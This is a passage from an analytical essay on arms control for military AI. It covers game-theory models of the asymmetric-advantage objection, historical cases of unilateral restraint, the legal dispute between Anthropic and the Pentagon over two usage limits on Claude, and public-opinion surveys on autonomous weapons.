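A weapon then needs a connection between the software and whatever steers or fires it. It also needs testing in realistic conditions, which OpenAI's contract requires for any use in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. Armed forces may not always test enough. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that proper testing usually takes much longer than the four 2025 contracts allow. DefenseScoop asked how the Pentagon had vetted the models before awarding those contracts and did not get a full answer.

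These military parts are a real form of separation, but outsiders would have trouble seeing most of them:

| Military part | What an outsider might observe | What would usually stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled military data | A public contract to collect or label the data | The files, which are easy to copy and move |
| Secure network | Buildings, power use and some contracts | Which models run there, and for what |
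| Link to a weapon | Parts recovered after an attack | The connection in an unused weapon, and often the software |
| Testing | Trials with real vehicles in the open | Simulations and most of the results |

The link to a weapon is the most useful of these parts for a ban, because a connection between a targeting model and a warhead has no innocent explanation. The other parts can have one. A secure network may host payroll software as well as a targeting system, so finding one shows who the user is but not what the user is doing. Military data can likewise train a system that helps medics.

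The best public evidence of such connections comes from drones already used in attacks. In peacetime, inspectors would have to open unused weapons, and watching trials from a distance would not usually reveal whether the drone or a pilot had chosen the target.

### Civilian AI as a military target

Sharing technology also endangers civilians. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that data centres, models and even researchers could become lawful targets if armed forces rely on them. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object loses its protection if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage at the time.

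A data centre that runs an army's targeting software during a war could meet both conditions, even if most of its customers are hospitals and shops. The attacker would still have to take precautions and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. The case for attacking a data centre that trained the model two years earlier and now serves only civilians would be much weaker, because bombing it would not affect the copies the army already has.

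The worry that individual researchers could become lawful targets seems overstated, at least under existing law. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and publishing a model that an army later adapts would not normally count as direct participation. Engineers who work inside a military facility are in more danger, because an enemy may lawfully attack the facility while they are there.

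Some safeguards on military use could put civilians at greater risk. OpenAI keeps its models in the cloud partly so that nobody can install them in an autonomous weapon. But if an army depends on a distant data centre instead of running a model on its own laptops, its enemy has a reason to attack the data centre. The danger to civilians depends on whether they share the building. OpenAI doesn't specify in its public account where the classified models run.

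Simmons-Edler and colleagues want treaties or agreed norms to define when AI infrastructure, including models, data, computing and personnel, counts as a military objective. The rules would also set thresholds for dual-use facilities and legal boundaries for people who contribute to open-source projects. Clearer rules would help companies decide which military and civilian work to keep apart, but an army could also use a threshold to work out how much it can place in a civilian data centre before the centre loses its protection.

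They also want universities and companies to publish their own rules for keeping civilian research independent. Institutions would disclose military funding and commit to separating civilian and military staff, models, infrastructure and money. Students and junior researchers would join classified projects only if they had clearly chosen to. Review boards, like those that already assess biological research, could examine a project's possible military consequences. The aim is partly to protect openness, because governments may restrict publications and travel if they see all AI research as militarily important.

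Universities could adopt the rules on funding and students fairly easily, and outsiders could check whether they follow some of them. The rules would have less effect in China, where government policy pushes civilian universities towards military work. They also would not stop an army from using research published by civilian laboratories.

Separate models would be the hardest part of separating military AI from civilian AI. Michael told reporters that the reason for buying from several AI companies is that the leading company changes every month, maybe every week. An army that insisted on its own model would have to pay to train it and might still fall behind. Separate servers would cost much less, and the Pentagon already runs commercial models on networks closed to the public.

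## The objection that restraint hands rivals an advantage

A government might refuse to sign a ban on some kind of military AI because it expects its rivals to build the weapon anyway, even if states could write the ban clearly and check compliance fairly well. The asymmetric-advantage objection is that a party that restrains itself loses ground to rivals that do not. This is more worrying when states can't tell military AI from civilian AI, because a rival can then break its promise unnoticed.

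### Who makes the objection

Kurzweil asks whether we "would really want our side to observe" a ban on lethal autonomous weapons while hostile forces ignore it. He imagines an enemy sending a force of AI-controlled war machines, and expects readers to want an even more intelligent force to defeat them. He thinks this is the main reason the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a ban, has made little progress. China endorsed the campaign in 2018, but later clarified that it supported a ban only on using the weapons, not on developing them. Kurzweil suspects that even this limited support is strategic, since American autonomous weapons could put China at a disadvantage.

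American policy rests on similar reasoning. In a memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". It wants to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and tells staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not always do what their operators intend.

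Chinese defence officials want to capture the "new commanding heights" of the future battlefield, according to New Paradigms Forum's *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*. The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* reports that the United States, Russia and several other countries have accelerated their work on such weapons. Each says it must do so to stop its adversaries from gaining an advantage.

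Palantir, the company behind the Maven system, made the same case in a 22-point manifesto in April 2026. *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes its claim that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about AI weapons. DW quotes another point, that the only open question is who will build these weapons and for what purpose. Palantir sells military software, so it would profit if governments agreed, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

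People who favour limits take the objection seriously too. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI signed a non-binding declaration of principles, and the United States and China did not sign. In Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, says governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but don't want to limit themselves compared with adversaries. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just refused to let the Pentagon use his company's models in fully autonomous weapons, but in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* he worries that "we may need to keep up" with other countries' weapons.

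### What the objection assumes

The most alarming version of the objection is roughly that a rival secretly gives its drones the ability to find and attack targets without operators, and that this ability wins wars. The state that kept its promise finds out too late to build the same thing before it loses.

This objection depends on four premises: rivals will not hold back, the capability is decisive, nobody can detect cheating in time, and catching up is slow. If a rival arms openly, the objection no longer needs the premise about cheating, but it still needs the other three.

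The statements from Washington, Moscow and Beijing are good evidence that none of them will hold back first. They are weaker evidence of what each would do if the others held back, because each government justifies its programme by pointing to its rivals.

It is much less clear whether the capability is decisive. Elise Annett, writing for the National Defense University in Washington, expects faster decision-making to prove decisive. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, describes how this could happen. A swarm of drones overwhelms human defenders, who then also hand more decisions to machines. But it also warns that AI isn't always trustworthy. In the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, participants noted that American strategy implicitly assumes a technological lead automatically becomes a military one.

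Cheating is hard to detect for the same reasons that AI falls in the dead zone of arms control. The evidence is mixed on how quickly a state that held back could catch up with a rival that cheated. EdgeRunner AI needed about three months to adapt a civilian model for soldiers, but an army can't build drone factories or train units that fast.

### A game between two states

A simple game shows how much these premises matter. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to arm or hold back. The numbers below are made up to illustrate how much each state values each outcome, with A's payoff listed first.

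| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by arming whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both arm and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Brekelmans had in mind. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, uses autonomous weapons as an example of it.

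*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the objection as a formula:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

Here ψ is a positive number that measures how much the rival's strength matters. A state that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure. But if both give up the same amount of capability and ψ is 1, neither loses any security. The formula is therefore mainly an argument against pausing alone.

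The prisoner's dilemma also depends on arming alone being the best outcome. It might not be, if the weapon is unreliable, provokes other countries or could escape its owner's control. Suppose arming alone is worth only 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same. Each state now prefers to hold back if the other does. If p is the chance that B holds back, A can expect:

holding back: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

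arming: 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

Holding back is better only when p is more than two thirds, so a government that thinks the odds are even will still arm. But inspections that raised A's estimate of p from 50 to 70 percent would change its decision, whereas in the original game A has no reason to hold back even if it is certain that B will.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* recounts that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms competition between wary states in both forms. In the second, which theorists call a stag hunt or trust dilemma, states can arm against each other even though all of them would prefer not to.

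Katzke and Futerman argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because racing raises the risk of a great-power war and of losing control of the AI. Their argument is reasonable for superintelligence but less convincing for a small drone that picks its own targets. Such a drone may kill the wrong people, but it is unlikely to threaten the survival of the state that launched it. The prisoner's dilemma may well be the better model for these drones, at least once they work reliably.

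### When cheating comes to light late

States also deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that cheats now can lose others' cooperation later. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is the value of a payoff next round relative to the same payoff now. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) also interprets d as the chance that the interaction continues.

Take the original payoffs and suppose that both states begin by holding back. A then arms in secret. B discovers this after a detection lag of k rounds, and both arm for good. A gets 4 per round until the discovery and 2 afterwards, instead of a steady 3. Averaged over time, holding back is at least as good if:

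3 ≥ 4(1 − dᵏ) + 2dᵏ, which simplifies to dᵏ ≥ ½

d must be at least 0.5 with a lag of one round, and at least about 0.84 with a lag of four. In both cases, the period after the discovery has to matter to A at least half as much as it would if it began today. A government that expects a war before anyone could catch it cheating may not care that much about the later period, so restraint is most likely to fail when relations are worst.

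Research on other versions of the game supports the same conclusion. In *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (2025), cooperation becomes harder as news of cheating takes longer to spread. But *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) cites a proof by Fudenberg and colleagues that players who see each other's moves late can still cooperate if they wait long enough before responding.

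This calculation favors restraint by assuming that A's head start disappears once B has armed too. If A instead still gets 2.5 per round after the discovery, dᵏ must be at least two thirds. If A gets 3 or more, no amount of patience is enough, because even after the discovery A does at least as well as it would have by keeping its promise. Good detection therefore can't sustain an agreement if even a short head start is decisive.

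*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models catching up in more detail, though for a pause in developing the most advanced AI rather than a weapons ban. Gan stresses that the numbers are illustrative. In the example, the follower starts six months behind the leader. If the leader stops, the follower takes about twelve months to catch up, because most of its progress came from copying the leader and it has less left to copy as the gap closes. The leader can therefore pause alone for a while and keep its lead, but not indefinitely.

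If both sides pause, each must be able to discover a violation and restart before the violator catches up or pulls ahead. In Gan's model, the time available shrinks because both sides keep acquiring chips. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Taking ten months to discover a violation would be soon enough if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year in.

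Gan also finds that monitoring doesn't have to be very good to deter cheating. With the payoffs he uses, a 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating unattractive. But at that detection rate, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, so this level of monitoring is unlikely to reassure its rival's generals.

### Shared technology speeds up both sides

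The difference between a lethal robot and a harmless one may be little more than a few lines of code, as Communications of the ACM points out. This makes a ban easier to break, because a cheater can convert civilian technology quickly. But its rival can use the same technology to respond. The cheater's lead is:

lead = detection lag + responder's conversion time − cheater's conversion time

If both sides need the same time for conversion, the violator's lead equals the time its rival takes to detect the violation. Suppose conversion takes three months, and B discovers A's violation after one month and starts its own conversion. A gets the weapon after three months and B after four, so A has it alone for one month. The lead would still be one month if conversion took a week or two years.

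Fast conversion still has a drawback, because it removes B's warning. In the three-month case, B learns of the violation two months before A's weapon is ready, and can threaten sanctions or start its own programme. If conversion takes a week and B needs a month to notice, A will have had the weapon for about three weeks by the time B finds out. Quick conversions also leave fewer traces, so B may take even longer to notice. A could also store the software until a war begins, in which case B would discover it during the first attack.

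The assumption of equal conversion times may also be wrong. An army that has spent years avoiding autonomous weapons may lack labelled pictures of enemy vehicles, suitable drones and trained units. If A needs three months to convert and B needs nine, and B takes a month to detect that A has started, A gains a seven-month lead. B can reduce this danger by continuing to research the technology and practise against it. But the same preparations would help B to cheat, and A may be unable to tell whether B is guarding against a violation or planning one.

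### Restraint on conditions

Kurzweil's question assumes that a state would keep observing a ban after its enemies broke it. A state could instead promise to observe the ban only as long as its enemies do. Britain, France and the Soviet Union attached this condition to the 1925 Geneva Gas Protocol, declaring that it would no longer bind them if others violated it, according to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). CNAS also notes that Germany never used gas in the Second World War against powers that could retaliate.

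A conditional promise is a good answer to the objection if the state can detect violations and is able and willing to respond. Sceptics doubt that it would be willing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a Virginia think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violations and keeps following an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. If so, American conditions are less of a threat than they appear. But governments could correct this behaviour without giving up agreements.

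Conditions are also harder to apply when there are many rivals. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations warns that a ban would leave law-abiding nations less able to defend themselves against rogue nations. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* adds that non-state groups would build the weapons too. A great power might tolerate a militia with a few autonomous drones, since it could defeat the militia in other ways, but it would worry much more about another great power having such weapons.

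The objection therefore applies more directly to unilateral restraint than to a verified treaty. A side that holds back alone has to bet on its rival's goodwill. Coe and Vaynman explain that if monitoring caught cheating immediately, neither side would need to trust the other. Against a verified treaty, the objection becomes a doubt about whether monitoring would be good enough and the response fast enough. That doubt is serious for military AI, but it is different from the claim that rivals will never stop.

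Adversaries sometimes sign agreements even when they expect to be deceived. Vaynman finds that during periods of domestic political uncertainty, such states may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. States that previously relied on informal understandings tend to choose lighter monitoring.

### Limits on use and weapons of doubtful value

A state could also develop and keep autonomous weapons but promise not to use them, or to use them only in certain ways. China has taken a position close to this. Such a policy largely removes the problem of catching up, because a state that already has the weapon can respond to a violation within days.

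A state that limits only how it uses military AI can still build the weapons, so it loses less if a rival cheats. But its rivals see a finished arsenal and only a promise not to use it, and such promises have often been broken in wartime. Limits on use may therefore make cheating more likely.

A country loses little by giving up a weapon of doubtful value, even if rivals keep it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, the American military resisted autonomous weapons for many years because it worried about their legality, about controlling them and about hitting its own troops. Amodei raised a similar concern in February 2026, when he told CBS News that AI systems were "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons.

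Unreliability is a sound reason for a state to hold back from a weapon, whatever its rivals do, but only until the weapon improves. Amodei himself said that he was not categorically against fully autonomous weapons. This reply to the objection is therefore strongest for unreliable weapons, which would give rivals the least advantage anyway.

A state that gives up one kind of autonomous weapon may have other defences. Kurzweil assumes that the best answer to intelligent war machines is a more intelligent one. That may be right against a large swarm of drones, which human gunners could hardly stop. But a system that shoots down drones doesn't have to target people, so a ban on autonomous weapons that do could still allow it. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on how broad the proposed ban is.

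### Duties that do not depend on the enemy

Some limits bind a state even if its enemy ignores them, such as the ban on deliberately attacking civilians. When CBS asked Amodei about adversaries catching up, he asked whether war crimes by an adversary would justify doing the same. He added that he was not saying autonomous weapons amounted to war crimes.

*Banning Autonomous Weapons* goes further and argues that fully autonomous weapons are inherently unlawful. On this view, security depends on respect for legal principles, so nobody may build the weapons just because a rival has decided to.

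Some opponents of a ban accept part of this argument. Kathleen McKendrick, a British Army major, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer* that a machine can't judge whether harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The law of war requires that judgement, so she concludes that it already effectively prohibits unpredictable systems that decide on their own to attack. She adds that no sensible commander would want a weapon with unpredictable results. Even the Department of War, which rejects suppliers' restrictions on its use of AI, demands freedom only for lawful uses.

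States disagree about what the law already forbids. The Heritage Foundation rejects the claim that autonomous weapons will never be able to distinguish soldiers from civilians or limit harm to bystanders as the law requires. If some can, existing duties would not rule those weapons out, and a government deciding whether to give them up would again have to consider what its rivals might do. Where the law does require restraint, the disadvantage is no smaller, but a state has to accept it, as it already does when it fights an enemy that hides among civilians.

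## What past cases of restraint and opinion surveys show

Governments and companies have sometimes given up a military capability, or refused to supply one, while their rivals carried on. Some lost little, usually because they gave up something they didn't much need. Others changed their minds once a threat grew or a competitor took their place.

### Germ weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whether or not other countries did the same. He limited research to defence, such as vaccines, and ordered the military to dispose of its stocks. In February 1970, he extended the decision to toxins. By 1973 the United States had destroyed its arsenal, which had a production plant in Arkansas and more than two decades of research behind it.

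The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its own programme in secret. An organisation called Biopreparat ran much of the work under the cover of civilian pharmaceutical research, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

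Two premises of the asymmetric-advantage objection therefore held: the rival did not hold back, and detection took well over a decade. But the weapons were not decisive. The United States still had its nuclear arsenal, and there is no good evidence that the Soviet programme won Moscow a war or a concession. That was partly luck, since the weapons could have killed enormous numbers of people if anyone had used them.

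Nixon also gave up less than it might seem. *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), Jonathan Tucker's history of the renunciation, describes doubts about the weapons' military value, since they acted slowly, depended on the weather and added little to nuclear deterrence. Officials also worried that American research was showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. And the announcement was good publicity while critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The case is therefore good evidence about giving up a weapon of doubtful value, but not about giving up one that an army relies on.

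It's hard to say whether American restraint encouraged the Soviet Union to cheat. Soviet work on biological weapons went back to the 1920s, and some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the American renunciation was a trick. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence contributed to this belief by using double agents to feed Moscow false information about a continuing secret programme. If so, the Soviet leadership may have thought it was keeping up. A state that gave up a military use of AI could easily have the same problem, because its rivals would struggle to confirm that it had stopped.

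### Tests that destroy satellites

In April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris promised that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight up from Earth to hit a satellite. Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed one of its own old satellites with such a missile. The explosion created more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track and forced the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter.

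Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea joined the American pledge not to destroy satellites in missile tests by the end of 2022, and more than 35 countries had done so within two years. In December 2022 the United Nations General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the same pledge. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. Besides the United States, these three are the only countries that have destroyed a satellite with a missile, and none of them has made the pledge, so it has mostly attracted countries that had no such tests to give up.

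No country conducted another destructive test in the three years after the pledge. The pledge may have helped, but Russia, China and India also have satellites that debris could hit, and a country that has already shown its missile works has less reason to test it again.

The United States gave up very little when it pledged not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. It had already destroyed a satellite in 2008 with an interceptor fired from a ship, and it kept its interceptors. The pledge allows research, possession and tests that don't hit anything. The United States also has more satellites than any other country, so it had the most to lose from debris.

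Cheating would also be obvious, because radars around the world would detect the debris within hours. The pledge is therefore an encouraging precedent for limits on visible behaviour, but a poor one for limits on hidden software.

### Landmines on Russia's border

The 1997 landmine treaty is a better test of the objection, because many armies consider anti-personnel mines useful. Russia, the United States and China never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland joined between 2003 and 2012, giving up a weapon that Russia, their most dangerous neighbour, kept.

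All five have now left. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February 2026. In a joint statement in March 2025, the Polish and Baltic defence ministers said that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more flexibility and freedom of choice. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said his country faced no immediate military threat but wanted more ways to prepare for a changed security environment.

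The treaty doesn't let a withdrawal take effect while the withdrawing country is in an armed conflict, so Ukraine instead notified the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. The treaty has no provision for suspension. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy pointed out that Russia had never joined the treaty and was using mines heavily, which is almost a pure example of the asymmetric-advantage objection.

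These withdrawals are strong evidence that states will abandon a ban on a useful weapon when they fear an attack from an enemy that ignores it, but weaker evidence that the ban had harmed the states that left. The five had accepted the imbalance for at least a decade, and none had lost a battle or territory because of it. The main change was Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The following year, Russian minefields slowed Ukraine's counteroffensive, and other armies could see how useful mines were.

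Military need may be only part of the explanation. Leaving the treaty also sent a signal to Moscow and to voters at home, and leaving at about the same time reduced the diplomatic damage to each country. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty, arguing that preserving the stigma against mines was important. However, its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and Finland's is more than 1,300, so Norway gives up less by going without mines.

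The treaty's members could safely wait partly because mines are simple, so a country that changes its mind can buy or build them fairly quickly. Autonomous weapons would take longer to restore because they also need drones and trained units.

### Google and Project Maven

When a company refuses military work, its rivals are other suppliers as well as foreign armies. In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, then a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone footage with image-recognition software. Several thousand employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and some resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies meant mainly to injure people.

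The pledge allowed some military work, and Google said it would continue to help armed forces with tasks such as cybersecurity and training. It is unclear whether the pledge would have ruled out Maven, since the software marked objects for human analysts and didn't fire at anything. Like the ban on lasers "specifically designed" to blind, the pledge depended on a product's main purpose, which is hard to establish for software that finds trucks in a video.

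After Google gave up its small Maven contract, Palantir and other companies took over the work, and the programme grew into the Maven Smart System, which now supports targeting decisions. The withdrawal shows that employees could influence their company's decisions, but there is little sign that it affected the Pentagon's capabilities.

In February 2025 Google removed its list of things it would not build. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and the senior executive James Manyika cited a global competition for leadership in AI and said that democracies should lead. This sounds like the asymmetric-advantage objection, but Google also had commercial reasons. Since 2022 it had shared in a Pentagon cloud-computing deal worth up to $9 billion. Among its competitors, OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta had opened its models to American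 national security agencies that November. Google's managers had also become less tolerant of protest, and in 2024 they fired about 50 people after sit-ins over a contract with Israel. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these factors mattered.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the armed forces and objected to only two uses of its model, Claude. The most detailed account of the dispute is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026).

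American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under a usage policy less restrictive than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 the policy allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At first the Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security problem. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then the July 2025 contract.

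In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. A promise to stay within the law would not cover those uses. Constantin (2026) likewise explains in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused the phrase because American law permits domestic surveillance.

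A Pentagon spokesman said that the department wanted neither of the two uses, so the disagreement was mostly about who should decide. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. An armed force would understandably dislike that. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) objects to the "operational uncertainty" created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief supporting the government.

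On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new term. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

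Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He made the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. On 4 March Michael nevertheless sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote that they were "very close here".

### Why two courts disagreed

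The two laws led to two lawsuits. Lin heard one in California, and a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other and ruled on 25 September.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may "manipulate" a product |
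| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The rulings conflict less than they seem to on the meaning of "supply chain risk". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Washington judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. They held that the 2018 law is broader and that its application depends on what Anthropic does, not why.

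The two rulings do conflict on free speech. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. The Washington majority saw no causal link between the criticism and the government's action. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints a passage in which Judge Gregory Katsas points out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, but the Pentagon took no action against it throughout 2024 and 2025, and acted only when the contract talks failed.

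Katsas's timeline is good evidence that the refusal set off the dispute, but it explains less well why the punishment was so broad. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to do so. The two courts were also, to some extent, judging different acts. The Washington case concerned only the Pentagon's own supply chain, while Lin was also ruling on Trump's order to all agencies and on Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

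Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington, arguing that the 2018 law was meant for deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not for a contractor that openly enforces its terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law has remained in force since March.

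### What the refusal cost

Michael expected the Pentagon to move the last tenth of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by the end of September. His figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and they measure how much work has moved, not how well the new models do it. But OpenAI had signed a classified agreement on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline, so the Pentagon was never without a supplier. Anthropic's refusal disrupted the Pentagon's work for some months but does not seem to have deprived it of a capability.

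The cost to Anthropic is disputed. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the company says the designation has lost it billions of dollars in business. The Washington court was less sure in April, when it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. In its order, excerpted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the court cited evidence that Anthropic had benefited financially. Amodei had told employees that the public saw them as heroes and that their app was second in the App Store.

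The government also kept working with Anthropic where it had no good substitute. Lin's order cites April news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, the company's model for finding software flaws. A supplier can probably refuse more if nobody else can match its product.

### Separating uses by contract

Anthropic's two limits fit in one sentence and left the Pentagon free to use the same model for everything else. No restriction on the technology itself could have left those other uses open.

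But Anthropic could not enforce them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and had no access to the risk scores recorded by a monitoring tool in the military version. It might therefore never have found out if the Pentagon had used Claude for a forbidden purpose. It also could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it.

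The Pentagon probably fought so hard over a limit it could have ignored partly because written terms still matter to an organisation with lawyers, auditors and employees who might report a violation. The government was also worried that more limits would follow. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, on the "very real prospect of new red lines".

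Anthropic could have tried to train Claude to refuse forbidden tasks. That might have been more effective, but this kind of control is what alarmed the majority of the Washington judges. When Anthropic denied having any remote switch, they replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. They also took seriously the possibility that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

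So a supplier will find it hard to enforce a limit that exists only on paper, and may be excluded if it imposes one that works. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes Henderson's warning that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is "willing and able to enforce" restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA is a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court, but the warning seems a fair reading of the ruling. Henderson added that whoever replaces Anthropic will also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

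The dispute is therefore evidence against relying on companies to separate military uses of AI on their own, but it is weaker evidence against a law or treaty. A contract binds one supplier and one customer, and the customer can switch suppliers. A law against the same two uses would apply whichever model the Pentagon bought, and "all lawful uses" would then exclude them.

### What surveys measure

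Whether governments pass such laws may depend partly on voters. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter reported a survey of 1,000 Americans in which 55 percent opposed autonomous weapons and 26 percent supported them. In a survey of nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries, published in 2021 and conducted by the polling company Ipsos for Human Rights Watch, 62 percent opposed using such weapons in war and 21 percent supported it.

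The wording of the Ipsos question probably affected the answers. It described the weapons as selecting and attacking targets "without human intervention", unlike current drones, where humans do this. It did not mention that an enemy might have such weapons, or that they might save soldiers' lives.

In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz tested whether such details change people's answers. He ran two survey experiments that gave Americans different descriptions of the situation. Those who read that other countries or non-state groups were developing autonomous weapons were significantly more supportive of developing them too. People were also much more supportive of using the weapons when this would protect American troops. So the objection does persuade people, at least in a survey where nobody argues against it.

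In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested three other reasons for opposing autonomous weapons on a large sample of Americans: that the weapons make mistakes, that nobody is responsible for those mistakes, and that being killed by a machine is undignified. Attitudes clearly depended on how error-prone people thought the weapons were compared with human-operated ones. The other two concerns made less difference. If that is right, public opposition may shrink as the technology improves, much like the military's own reluctance. But the experiment didn't test the effect of a rival's weapons, so it neither confirms nor weakens Horowitz's result.

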